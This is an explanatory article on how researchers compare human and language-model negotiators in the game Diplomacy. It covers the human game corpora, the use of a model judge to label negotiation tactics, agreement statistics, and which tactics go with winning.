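# How language-model negotiators differ from humans in strategic dialogue games, and what fine-tuning changes

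## Diplomacy and the record of how people negotiate in it

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players need each other's help to get far but are free to break their promises. It is a strategic dialogue game, meaning that people win it partly by talking. Researchers have used its message logs for more than a decade to study trust, persuasion and lying. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now negotiate in the game too, and newer studies compare them with people. For example, in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) gave language models the board and conversation that a human player had faced, and compared the models' replies with human messages. Any such comparison needs a record of human play, and the choice of record determines whose habits the models are measured against.

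### The rules

The board is a map of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each player runs one of seven powers: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia or Turkey. Players draw their powers at random, and this is the only element of chance, according to the rulebook for Renegade Game Studios' edition. Of the map's 75 provinces, 34 contain a supply centre, a scoring province that also maintains one army or fleet. A power starts with three or four centres. After each autumn, it gains or loses units as its number of centres changes. The first power to hold 18 centres wins. If no power reaches 18, the surviving players can agree to a draw.

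A game year has two seasons, spring and autumn. In each season, the players first talk, mostly in private pairs. They may say anything, and nothing they say is binding. Each player then writes secret orders for all of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A phase is one round of talk and the orders that follow it. Players call the version with messages "full press" and the silent version "gunboat".

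Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* list four orders: hold, move, support and convoy (a fleet carries an army over water). Every unit has a strength of one, so a unit that attacks an occupied province alone only ties, and the defender stays in place. A neighbouring unit can break the tie by giving up its own move for the turn and adding its strength to another unit's, even if that unit belongs to a different power. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an English army in Belgium that attacks a German army in the Ruhr. The attack fails alone but succeeds if a French army in Burgundy supports it. Only the French player can write that order, so England has to persuade France to help. A fourth power can also intervene by attacking the supporting unit. According to the *Quick Start Rules*, such an attack cancels the support unless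 it comes from the province that the support is aimed at.

These rules lead players to cooperate and then turn on each other. The seven powers start out roughly level, and a single power seldom has enough units near a target to take it alone. Yet only one player can win outright. According to the Wizards of the Coast rulebook, a player needs help from others to survive but must eventually stand alone to win. Allies often settle for a shared result, which carries less prestige, and any of them may decide that a solo win is within reach. In the online games that Niculae and colleagues analysed, a friendship was about five times as likely to turn into hostility as a hostile pair was to become friends. A friendship two seasons old had a 35 percent chance of ending, and pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more still had a 23 percent chance of a betrayal.

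### A promise and the orders that follow it

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what researchers look for when they compare players' messages with their orders. England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the stretch of sea to the south. England writes to Germany that a German fleet in Sweden could go on to take St Petersburg from Russia, and promises to support the move into Sweden. Germany agrees, though before the conversation it had planned to send the fleet to the North Sea.

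Suppose both keep their word. Germany orders its fleet to Sweden, and England orders its fleet in Norway to support the move. If a Russian unit is in Sweden, it is outnumbered two to one and has to leave. Because England suggested the move and Germany had not previously planned it, Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as a successful persuasion by England.

Suppose instead that Germany says yes and then orders the fleet to attack Norway. This is a broken commitment, in which a player says they will make a move but their final orders do not contain it. England has used its fleet's turn to help Germany. The attack would fail on its own, one against one, but it would succeed with support from a second German unit.

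Suppose Germany agrees to go to Sweden, becomes worried about France, and moves to Denmark without telling England. Germany may have meant what it said at the time, but its orders still show a broken commitment, because that measure compares statements with moves and ignores motive. A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false, and usually only the speaker can report one. Deception is broader than either. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue. Records of human play differ in whether they capture broken commitments, lies or deception.

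### Three meanings of "human-like"

A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and writes by picking one word after another. A model trained only to predict the next word is called a base model. Developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Preference tuning, which most chatbots have been through, moves the model towards answers that human raters approve of. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example replies, which in the Diplomacy work are messages that human players wrote.

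When researchers report that a model has become more human-like, they can mean any of three things. The first is that its style is similar to people's, so it uses negotiation tactics such as apologising, reassuring and explaining its reasoning about as often as they do. The second is that it makes the choices people make (for example, when playing Germany, it moves to Sweden in the same situations as they do) or can predict where a given person will move. The third is that other players take the model for a person.

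Success in one sense implies little about success in the others. A model could apologise as often as people do but always at the wrong moment, or predict moves well but be unable to write a convincing sentence. Playing well doesn't help much with passing for a person either. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero, the Diplomacy system that Meta presented in 2022, beats people in nearly every game, but its opponents can reliably tell which player it is.

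### Two collections of human games

Li and colleagues use two collections of human messages. The smaller comes from a study of lying, *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), for which Denis Peskov and colleagues recruited people to play twelve games. It contains 17,289 messages, according to the University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset page. Senders marked each message as true or false, and recipients marked whether they believed it, though some recipient marks are missing.

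Three years later Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, reused these games to study tactics. They split the messages into sentences and kept those that had at least five words and that the sender had marked as true. Crowd workers then labelled a sample of 16,000. Most of their labels were too inconsistent to use, so five annotators with master's degrees in linguistics relabelled about 6,000 of the sentences. Li and colleagues call the result the "It Takes Two" corpus and describe it as 11,366 messages from 10 games. By "messages" they probably mean sentences, since the annotators labelled each sentence separately.

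Both filters exclude relevant messages. Many friendly chat messages, such as "Thanks!" or "So sorry!!" sent on their own, have fewer than five words, so the corpus probably understates how often people use the warmer tactics. The restriction to true statements matters more. Jaidka and colleagues imposed it to control for differences between senders, which is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the lies, which are part of why people play the game. The labels can therefore only show how players reason or reassure when they are being sincere.

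For the human standard itself, Li and colleagues turned to webDiplomacy, a site where people play by text message. A round of talk and orders on such platforms can take one to three days. The site's administrator licensed them 4,000 games, which he had picked in several steps. He began with games that contained messages. He then drew up a list of "quality players", who had to have:

- joined more than five games
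- an Elo rating (a running estimate of skill from past results) above 105, and 120 of the site's points
- a reliability score above 70
- won more than one game, and more than 5 percent of the games they had played

He kept games in which more than three players were on this list, excluded any in which a player had failed to submit orders, and sampled 4,000 of the rest.

The player filter excludes only some of the newcomers, people who miss turns, and people who play socially and never win, because it requires just four of the seven players in a game to qualify. The bar for winning is also low. If every game had a single winner, an average player would win one game in seven, or about 14 percent, and the threshold is 5 percent. (Draws lower that average, but the description does not give the sample's draw rate.) The 4,000 games are therefore a record of mostly committed players who finish their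 games, not of experts. Desperate bargaining may also be scarcer in these logs than on the site as a whole, because losing players have the most reason to quit and the rule about missing orders excludes abandoned games.

### What people do before they betray

Niculae and colleagues studied whether players' messages reveal that they are about to betray an ally. They used 249 games from two online platforms, containing 145,000 messages. In one example, Germany proposes a joint campaign to its ally Austria and offers to support the Austrian armies. Austria calls the plan perfect, thanks its "Bruder", and promptly invades German territory.

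The researchers identified betrayals from the players' orders alone. Supporting another player's unit counts as a friendly act, and invading that player or supporting their enemy counts as hostile. A friendship requires at least two consecutive acts of support that the other side returns, spread over three seasons or more, with no gap longer than five seasons. A betrayal is a friendship that ends in at least two hostile acts, and whoever commits the first is the betrayer. The researchers matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of a game, that did not end in betrayal. They then compared the messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim was still helping.

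Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in the matched friendships (p = 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work). Betrayers and victims also sent unequal numbers of messages (p < 0.001), unlike lasting friends. Victims used more words about future plans than their betrayers did (p = 0.03), perhaps because only the victims still expected the friendship to last. This third result is weak evidence because more than a dozen cues were tested, but the first two are stronger. As the break approached, betrayers became less polite and victims more polite, which might mean that victims sensed trouble, or that their growing list of requests had begun to annoy the betrayers.

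The cues predict a break between allies, but only weakly. Niculae and colleagues used them to train a classifier to distinguish 663 seasons from friendships that later broke from 712 seasons from friendships that lasted. It was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing "lasting". A second classifier, which tried to identify the season just before the break, had an F1 score of 0.31 (F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). That is better than chance but far from useful as a warning. Of its false alarms, 39 percent were only early, falling within two seasons of the last friendly act.

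Niculae and colleagues also report that the classifier outperforms the human victims, who score at chance. The victims score at chance because the dataset includes only people who were still supporting their ally shortly before the attack, which excludes players who saw the betrayal coming and withdrew in time. The study shows that the messages contain some information that these victims did not act on, but it does not estimate how well Diplomacy players in general detect a coming betrayal.

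### What people mark as a lie

Peskov and colleagues had senders mark their own messages as true or false because a player's orders don't show what the player believed while writing. In one conversation on the University of Maryland page, Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey, Turkey suggests that both keep out of the Black Sea, and Russia agrees. Russia marked both its proposal and its agreement as lies, while Turkey marked both as true. Russia's later messages, about troop movements against Italy, are all marked true. By 1905 in the game's calendar, Russia had seven centres, Turkey had none, and Russia was apologising for the betrayal. Comparing promises with orders might have caught the second lie, but it would have had trouble with the first because "I would like an alliance" doesn't mention a specific move.

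In their last message, the player for Russia adds that it was cool to be in the study. The players knew that researchers would read their messages, and they had to label each one as honest or dishonest as they wrote it. Either fact could have changed how much they lied. The labels also depend on what a player is willing to call a lie, and someone who deceives others without saying anything false could go a whole game without labeling a message dishonest.

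Lies are a small share of the messages people write. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later study of the same twelve games, reports that deceptive messages about moves make up less than 1.7 percent of all messages. Lies of all kinds are more common, with 80 in the study's test sample of 1,000 messages. Of 344 messages in which experts had annotated a concrete negotiation, 59 (about 17 percent) were lies, but that set was used to train a lie detector and may not be typical. Jaidka and colleagues report that recipients marked only 4.3 percent of messages as untrustworthy.

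With lies this rare, averages are a poor guide to deception in the game. A model that never lied would resemble a person in more than nine messages out of ten, but it would leave out the lies that decided Russia's game against Turkey.

### Friendliness, trust and position

Jaidka and colleagues used the recipients' marks to study which kinds of message people believe. They trained classifiers on their labelled sentences, ran them over the whole corpus, and modelled how the predicted labels related to the recipient's judgement, controlling for the game and the length of the conversation. Contrary to their expectations, messages that were friendly or disclosed the sender's own plans were less likely to be believed, after controlling for the other tactics. They suggest, after the fact, that friendliness and talk about oneself are the least useful to the recipient.

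Another reading is that experienced players have learned that an ally who turns effusive may be about to attack, as Niculae and colleagues found. The two findings are consistent, but they concern suspicion and betrayal in different games, so neither shows that the suspicious players were right.

The evidence for the trust result is also weak. The labels came from classifiers, some of them poor, that were trained only on sincere sentences and then applied to lies as well. Tactics were nearly useless for predicting whether a particular message would arouse suspicion. The best model that used them had an F1 score of 0.072 on suspected messages. Its overall accuracy was about 94 percent, but assuming that every message is believed would be right about 96 percent of the time. A coefficient can be statistically significant even when predictions are this poor, but this one is not good evidence that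 being friendly in Diplomacy is a mistake.

Jaidka and colleagues had more success predicting which of two players in conversation would have the higher score at the end. They used a reward function, a formula fitted to past games that assigns a value to the states a player passes through. One version used only the player's place in the network of messages, meaning how many others they wrote to, how often, and whether they linked players who did not otherwise talk. It picked the right player 64 percent of the time. A version that added the rest of their information about the conversation reached 79 percent. They read this as evidence for the value of social influence, since a well-connected player hears more and controls what others hear. But a strong position could also be what makes a player well connected, because a power with many units has many neighbours who need something from it,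 while a power with one unit left receives few messages. Twelve games are too few to separate these two explanations.

Jaidka and colleagues are cautious about generalizing these findings. Their players were keen gamers who already knew the customs of Diplomacy. Ordinary internet users who had just learned the rules might write quite differently, and so might the same gamers in a salary negotiation.

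### Whose play to use as the standard

Negotiation style also varies with skill. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, told an interviewer that most elite players avoid lying, because their reputations follow them from one tournament to the next and nobody will work with a known cheat. In the webDiplomacy games, Li and colleagues found that winners use negotiation tactics more often than losers who hold the same number of supply centres, with the clearest differences at five and six centres. An average that weights all players equally hides these differences. A game with an outright winner has six players who did not win, so the average mostly describes unsuccessful negotiation.

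Copying ordinary players, mistakes included, makes sense for building a believable opponent for a casual game, but an effective negotiator is better modelled on winners. Using both groups in one study creates a problem. Li and colleagues measure how far a model is from people on 1,000 phases drawn from all stages of the webDiplomacy games, whatever the outcome, but they fine-tune the models on human messages only from phases in which the player's number of centres rose. If successful players write differently, a model that learned perfectly from those messages would still differ from the players it is compared with.

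## Labelling the tactics in a message

To compare how often people and models apologise, researchers must identify the messages that contain an apology. The 4,000 webDiplomacy games contain too many messages for a few people to read, so Li and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that labels messages in place of a human annotator. The judge receives one message at a time and answers eight yes-or-no questions, one for each negotiation tactic. All their later results on tactics are based on counts of these answers.

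### The eight tactics

Li and colleagues adapted their list from one by Jaidka and colleagues. The two groups chose the examples below from human messages.

| Tactic | What the message does | Example | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | States, suggests or asks about a move by the sender or recipient | "I am committed to supporting Munich holding" | Ethos |
| Shared information | Passes on news about a third player | "He has a serious Austria problem" | Ethos |
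| Reasoning | Justifies a move, or guesses what will happen next | "He stopped talking to me, so I bet he's trying to turn England" | Logos |
| Rapport | Builds trust and understanding between the two players | "Let's keep it between you and me!" | Pathos |
| Apology | Expresses regret | "Sorry I won't be able to cut off Gascony this turn" | Pathos |
| Personal thoughts | Reveals the sender's opinions or feelings | "So I'm in sort of a conflicted spot" | Pathos |
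| Compliment | Praises the recipient or their moves | "You are my favorite" | Pathos |
| Reassurance | Restores the recipient's confidence | "I promise I'll never let you down" | Pathos |

One message can use several tactics. In a webDiplomacy message quoted by Li and colleagues, a player argues for supporting an attack on Budapest because it would harm Austria, "our mutual enemy", and help "my only ally". The message combines a game move, a piece of reasoning and an attempt at rapport in two sentences.

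The headings in the last column come from Aristotle, who divided persuasion into ethos (appeals to the speaker's credibility), logos (appeals to logic) and pathos (appeals to emotion). Plans for moves are an odd fit for ethos. Jaidka and colleagues put them there because players establish their credentials by disclosing what they and others intend to do. This makes sense for a player who reveals that they are trying to make a deal with Russia, but the category also includes "Make sure you don't move Munich so that it can take my support", which is an instruction and reveals nothing about the sender's character. Their results don't support the classification either, since recipients were less likely to believe messages that disclosed the sender's plans.

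The pathos heading has the opposite problem. Li and colleagues justify all five of its tactics by their effect on trust, but trust in the speaker belongs under ethos. For example, they say that apologies repair trust and that personal thoughts build it by showing vulnerability. In an appendix where they count types of words instead of tactics, they move apologies and compliments to ethos. Their findings about "ethos" are therefore mostly about talk of moves, and the individual tactics are a more reliable guide than the headings.

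### Where the labels overlap

The tactics also overlap. In the original crowd task, workers first decided whether a message built rapport, and then whether it did so through a compliment, a reassurance, an apology or personal thoughts. In the judge's prompt, Li and colleagues turned these four kinds of rapport into separate questions alongside rapport itself, so an annotator who follows the crowd instructions will label an apology as both "apology" and "rapport".

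Some examples illustrate more than one category. The instructions label "You are my favorite" a compliment, while Jaidka and colleagues give it as an example of reassurance. "Let's keep it between you and me!" illustrates both rapport and personal thoughts. Greetings and thanks count as compliments, including "Okay, can do. Thanks!", so a chatbot that thanks everyone will get many compliment labels. Li and colleagues define reassurance as support for the recipient's position in the game, but most of the examples are promises of loyalty.

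The reasoning label is so broad that it's hard to write a message that doesn't qualify. It covers speculation about future moves and any discussion of past moves. Of the sentences that Jaidka and colleagues kept for this label, 79 percent were positive. Only about 10 percent of their sentences concerned a third player's move.

### Testing three judges on 128 messages

People find these distinctions difficult too. Jaidka and colleagues estimated their annotators' accuracy by averaging how often they used a label when it applied and how often they left it off when it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Crowd workers scored 0.58 on friendliness, and the trained linguists who replaced them reached only 0.65. The linguists labelled friendliness as a whole, so their labels can't be used to test whether a judge recognises an apology or a compliment.

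Li and colleagues therefore needed new labels. Three of them acted as experts and labelled 128 randomly selected messages from the "It Takes Two" corpus, following the instructions given to the crowd workers. Their agreement averaged 0.678 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They then gave the messages to three models with about eight billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). These were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and a version of the Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each model tried four prompts:

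- the eight questions alone
- the questions with example messages
- the crowd workers' full instructions
- the full instructions with example messages

All three judges did poorly with the questions alone. The instructions helped and the examples helped more. Qwen3-8B with both had the highest average agreement with the experts, so Li and colleagues chose it to label the webDiplomacy games. Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less than the models did, which is a good reason to prefer the judge to a crowd, but the crowd's agreement was low enough to be easy to beat.

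Li and colleagues also conclude that the prompt matters more than the size of the model, but their test can't show this because all three models are the same size. They compared twelve combinations of model and prompt on the same 128 messages and didn't check the best one on new messages, so its score is probably slightly too high.

The prompts make the procedure hard to repeat. The text mentions eight examples in total, but the printed template has room for three under each question, or 24 in all. The printed prompts also tell the model to look for underlined words, an instruction left over from the crowd workers' page, but plain text would not show the underlining. When Li and colleagues later compare models with people, they name a prompt that seems to contain the instructions without the examples. If so, the judge was given a weaker prompt in the comparison than in its best test.

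### Why the scores use AC1

Two annotators who say no to almost everything will agree almost all the time, even if neither can recognise the tactic. Agreement statistics try to correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

score = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pa is the share of messages on which the annotators agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a common choice, and AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as an alternative, differ only in how they estimate Pe. If p is the share of all answers that are "yes", then for a yes-or-no label:

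- Fleiss' kappa: Pe = p² + (1 − p)²
- AC1: Pe = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose two annotators check 128 messages for apologies. Both say yes to 2, both say no to 120, and they differ on 6. They agree on 122 messages, so Pa is 0.953. Of their 256 answers, 10 are yes, so p is 0.039.

For kappa, Pe is 0.925, and subtracting it leaves little agreement beyond chance, so the score is a mediocre 0.38 or so. For AC1, Pe is only 0.075, so the same answers get a nearly perfect score of about 0.95.

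Kappa and AC1 differ in what they compare the annotators' disagreements with. Two people who each answered yes to a few messages at random would disagree on about 10 of the 128. These annotators disagreed on 6, which is only a little better, and kappa reflects that comparison. AC1 in effect compares the 6 disagreements with about 118, so they barely lower the score. Gwet reasons that annotators guess only on hard cases, and that when nearly all the answers are the same, there were probably few hard cases.

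Li and colleagues chose AC1 because several of their tactics are rare, and kappa can make careful annotators look unreliable when one answer dominates. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports that the paradox becomes noticeable once one answer makes up more than about 60 percent of cases, and recommends AC1 in general.

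Data from Zec and colleagues also show why a low kappa can be worth taking seriously. Three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. One evaluator found four community trials, another found none and the third found six. They agreed on most of the 57 trials but clearly disagreed about what counted as a community trial. On another question, Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs. Evaluators who miss the same rare cases agree with each other, and this agreement raises AC1.

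The labels for the scores add to the confusion. Li and colleagues call the experts' 0.678 "substantial", but their chart of the judges' scores marks 0.61 as "moderate" agreement and 0.80 as "substantial". The usual scale, by Landis and Koch, counts 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. They also devised the scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1 at all.

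An average AC1 of 0.678 on yes-or-no labels means that two experts gave different answers between 16 and 32 percent of the time. The exact rate depends on the expected chance agreement, Pe, which lies between 0 and 0.5 for such labels.

### What a high score on a rare tactic means

In the apology example, suppose an expert and a model judge each label five messages as apologies, but only two of those messages are the same. If a program that always answers no replaces the judge, it disagrees with the expert on five messages, one fewer than the judge. AC1 therefore rises to 0.96, even though the program never finds an apology, while kappa drops to −0.02.

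A real classifier can be right about most sentences and still miss most of the ones it is meant to find. Jaidka and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, an early large language model, could identify sentences about another player's move. It labelled 87 percent of sentences correctly but found only 13 percent of those about another player's move. ALBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained on the labels, found 63 percent. For GPT-3, their figures give a kappa below 0.1 but an AC1 of about 0.85, which would be above the "substantial" threshold in the chart by Li and colleagues.

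A high AC1 on a rare tactic shows that the judge raises few false alarms, but gives little indication of how many real cases it misses. Assessing the judge on apologies requires both the share of expert-labelled apologies that it found and the share of its own apology labels that the experts accepted. Li and colleagues report such breakdowns for the human annotators but not for the judge, and with a rare tactic and 128 messages, they would have only a handful of cases to work with.

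The judges agreed best with the experts on apologies and compliments, but both are rare in the sample, so even a weak judge could have scored well on them. The result is still plausible for apologies because most of them contain the word "sorry". Agreement was around 0.80 for reassurance and in the middle of the range for rapport, reasoning, game moves and shared information.

Personal thoughts scored lowest, near 0.61. They are also rare, so rarity alone doesn't guarantee a high score. The low score points to a real problem, because it means the judge and the experts disagreed on between 20 and 39 percent of messages. Part of the difficulty may be telling personal thoughts from reasoning, since a player who writes "here's what I think" could be about to offer either.

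### How labelling errors reach the results

Some labelling errors shrink the measured difference between winners and losers without reversing it. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of the messages that use a tactic and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that do not. If winners use the tactic in 50 percent of their messages and losers in 30 percent, the judge will flag 42.5 percent of winners' messages and 27.5 percent of losers', so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Labelling more games will not correct this, because the judge's error rates stay the same.

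The judge's errors distort a comparison more when their rates differ between the groups. Suppose people and a model both apologise in 4 percent of their messages, and the judge catches 80 percent of the apologies in each group. It wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the people's other messages, which are blunt, but 10 percent of the model's, which are polite. The judge will report apologies in 3.7 percent of human messages and 12.8 percent of the model's. Its errors alone make the model appear to apologise more than three times as often as people do.

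*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how regression results change when model labels replace true ones. An effect can be statistically significant with both sets of labels and still have the wrong size or sign when estimated from the model's labels. These errors are especially likely when tactics overlap. If the judge confuses rapport with reassurance, a regression that includes both may attribute the effect of one to the other.

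Li and colleagues checked their judge only on human-written messages, from a corpus without lies or very short messages. They then used it on webDiplomacy messages, which include both, and on model-written messages. The model-written messages often run to several sentences, which gives the judge more places to find a tactic.

Two of the model messages printed in the paper seem to be mislabelled. One, from a fine-tuned Llama model, expresses hope that the game is going well, describes the sender as "a bit concerned" about the Balkans and offers to look for a solution. The other, from the R1-distilled model, praises the alliance's growing naval presence and expresses confidence of success. Both have a tick under "apology", though neither contains one. If the ticks came from the judge, as seems likely, it may be labelling politeness as apology. Two messages can't establish how often this happens,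 but such errors would distort a comparison between polite models and blunt people.

### Do judges favour model-written text?

Most research on bias in model judges concerns scoring, where the judge rates an answer or picks the better of two. Some judges overrate their own answers, but the size and direction of the bias vary widely. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found differences of −38 to +90 percent between models' ratings of their own answers and other judges' ratings of them. Bias towards models from the judge's own family was much smaller in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where large Gemma and Llama judges raised the win rates of smaller models from their families by 3.80 and 2.63 percent. Family bias is unlikely to explain much in the Diplomacy comparison, because the judge is a Qwen model and none of the negotiators is.

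A preference for familiar language could matter more. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour text that is predictable to them, even when they did not write it. A chatbot's tidy paragraph is probably more predictable to another model than a message in which a human player writes "lol" and misspells Marseilles. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, according to *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026). But these are biases in scoring, and they may not carry over to labelling, where the model decides whether a message contains, for example, a compliment.

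Even in scoring, bias is hard to separate from quality, since a judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed prose style as a clue by having ten models assess sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own and even slightly favoured others'. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The prompts that Li and colleagues print avoid this problem because they introduce every message as part of a conversation between people.

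Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, studied a task closer to labelling tactics. They asked models to mark passages in texts, including passages that used propaganda techniques, and compared the models' annotations with those of skilled human annotators. The models agreed only moderately with the humans across the three tasks. They made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers did, so a model can reasonably replace a paid annotator even if it gets many individual labels wrong.

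None of these studies tested whether a judge labels tactics in model-written messages that people do not see. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. A similar method would work for Diplomacy. Experts could label a few hundred human and model messages without knowing who wrote which, and researchers could then check whether the judge makes more mistakes on the model's messages.

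## Whether negotiation style goes with winning

After the judge labelled the webDiplomacy games, Li and colleagues compared how often players used each tactic with how well they did. They measured success in a game year by the change in a player's supply centres, so a player who went from five centres to seven scored +2. For a whole game, they used whether the player won.

### Tactics and yearly gains

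Li and colleagues counted how often each player used each tactic in a year and correlated the counts with the player's change in centres that year. All eight correlations are positive and statistically significant (each p < 0.000001). The last column of the table comes from a regression that also controls for message length and the other tactics.

| Tactic | Heading | Correlation with yearly gain (r) | Cohen's d | Regression coefficient |
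|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Ethos | 0.24 | 0.28 | +0.54 |
| Rapport | Pathos | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.41 |
| Shared information | Ethos | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Logos | 0.18 | 0.34 | −0.18 |
| Apology | Pathos | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Pathos | 0.15 | 0.38 | +0.01 |
| Reassurance | Pathos | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | Pathos | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.05 |

These correlations are modest, although the abstract describes them as strong. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is about 6 percent for game moves and under 2 percent for personal thoughts.

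The order of the tactics changes with the statistic used, so it doesn't need the explanations that Li and colleagues offer. They suggest, for example, that talk of game moves comes first because it reduces uncertainty, and that sharing information falls in the middle because it helps but also exposes the sender. Talk of game moves ranks first by correlation, but it has the smallest effect by Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Apologies have the largest. The correlations and d values also can't describe the same comparison, because a d of 0.28 would allow a correlation of at most about 0.14, and the table lists 0.24.

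### Why some tactics turn negative

A player who writes more has more chances to use every tactic, so the simple correlations may partly reflect how much people write. Li and colleagues therefore ran a regression, which estimates what each tactic adds when the other inputs stay the same. The inputs are the counts of all eight tactics, the numbers of sentences and tokens (words or parts of words), and interaction terms that let a tactic count for more or less in longer conversations.

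Game moves and rapport remain positively associated with winning. Rapport is listed as 0.51 in the text and 0.41 in the table, but it ranks second either way. The associations for apologies and compliments fall to nearly zero, while those for reasoning, shared information and reassurance become negative.

The coefficients only make sense per standard deviation. If they applied to raw counts, the coefficient for tokens (−0.11) would mean 11 fewer centres for every hundred tokens a player writes. A player who is one standard deviation above average in talk of moves gains about half a centre more in a year than a player who is average in everything. This benefit shrinks as players write more, falling to 0.30 at two standard deviations above the average number of sentences.

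The sign of a tactic can change because its simple correlation includes credit for whatever tends to accompany it. Li and colleagues justify controlling for length by citing correlations of at least 0.83. Their wording could refer to length and each tactic, or only to sentences and tokens. Suppose it is length and each tactic. In a simplified regression with one tactic and length, both in standard deviations, the tactic's coefficient is proportional to:

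(a − b × c) / (1 − c²)

- a is the tactic's correlation with yearly gain
- b is length's correlation with yearly gain
- c is the correlation between the tactic and length

Reassurance has a correlation of 0.147 with gains (a). Li and colleagues do not report the correlation between amount of writing and gains (b), so this calculation assumes it is 0.22. If the correlation between reassurance and amount of writing (c) is 0.83, the standardized coefficient for reassurance, controlling for amount of writing, is (0.147 − 0.183) / 0.311, or about −0.11. With these values, reassurance goes with gains, but less than the amount of writing around it would predict. The coefficient would be negative for any b above 0.18.

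Suppose two players each write 20 sentences in a year. One spends 12 on moves and 2 on reassurance, and the other spends 6 on moves and 8 on reassurance. In the simplified regression, a negative coefficient on reassurance means that players like the second tend to gain less, but it does not mean that the first player would have lost anything by adding one more sentence to calm a nervous ally.

Controlling for conversation length can also hide a real benefit. If reassurance keeps an ally talking, it makes the conversation longer, and comparing only conversations of equal length leaves out any benefit that comes from the added length.

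Rapport and reassurance are especially hard to separate because a reassuring message should usually get both labels, one with a positive coefficient and the other with a negative one.

The regression's p-values are probably also too small. The observations are not independent, because the same player appears year after year and one player's gain is often another's loss. The standard errors Li and colleagues describe account for uneven variance but not for this dependence.

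### The claim that logos and ethos pay

Li and colleagues conclude from the regression that logos and ethos are the most effective strategies and that players were sceptical of pathos. Their table contradicts this. Reasoning, the only logos tactic, has a coefficient of −0.18, which they omit from their list of negative results. Of the two ethos tactics, game moves has a large positive coefficient and shared information has a negative one. Pathos includes rapport, which has the second-largest positive coefficient in the table, as well as two tactics with coefficients near zero and two with negative ones.

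The table supports the narrower claim that, among people who write similar amounts, those who talk more about moves and build more rapport tend to gain more centres. Grouping the tactics under Aristotle's headings hides this pattern, because these two fall under different headings and each is grouped with a tactic that does badly.

### Predicting who will gain

Li and colleagues also trained three kinds of classifier to predict from the tactics whether a player would gain that year. All three were right about 61 percent of the time. Given one player who gained and one who did not, they ranked the player who gained above the other about 65 percent of the time.

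The paper compares the 61 percent with a baseline of 50 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. But the classifiers' precision and recall imply that about 46 percent of the cases were gains, so always predicting "no gain" would be right 54 percent of the time. The classifiers improve on that by about 7 points.

Some of those 7 points may come from message length, which was also an input. A classifier given only each player's message length and number of centres would show how much the tactics add, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

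In the gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, game moves scored highest for importance (18.7 percent), followed by rapport (11.6 percent). Reassurance scored 5.6 percent, and Li and colleagues count it among the most predictive tactics, arguing that well-timed emotional cues help. But an importance score measures only how much the classifier relies on an input, not whether the input predicts a gain or the lack of one. In the regression, reassurance has the most negative coefficient of the eight tactics, so the classifier could be using it as a sign that a player will not gain.

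### Winners and losers with equal centres

For the longer span, Li and colleagues compared the winner of each game with one randomly chosen loser. They counted the tactics each used per year and compared players who held the same number of centres, so that winners would not have higher counts merely because they had more units to discuss.

The gap between winners and losers is clearest at five and six centres. At five, winners averaged 19.95 tactics a year and losers 12.54 (d = 0.41). At six, the averages were 17.86 and 11.16 (d = 0.35). Winners also used significantly more tactics at four, seven and eight centres, but the differences were smaller.

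Li and colleagues' claim that winners lead in every phase of the game is too strong. At three centres, winners averaged fewer tactics than losers (6.25 against 8.56), though the margin of error is so wide that little can be concluded from the difference. At nine, ten and twelve centres, winners averaged more, but the differences were not significant on the main test.

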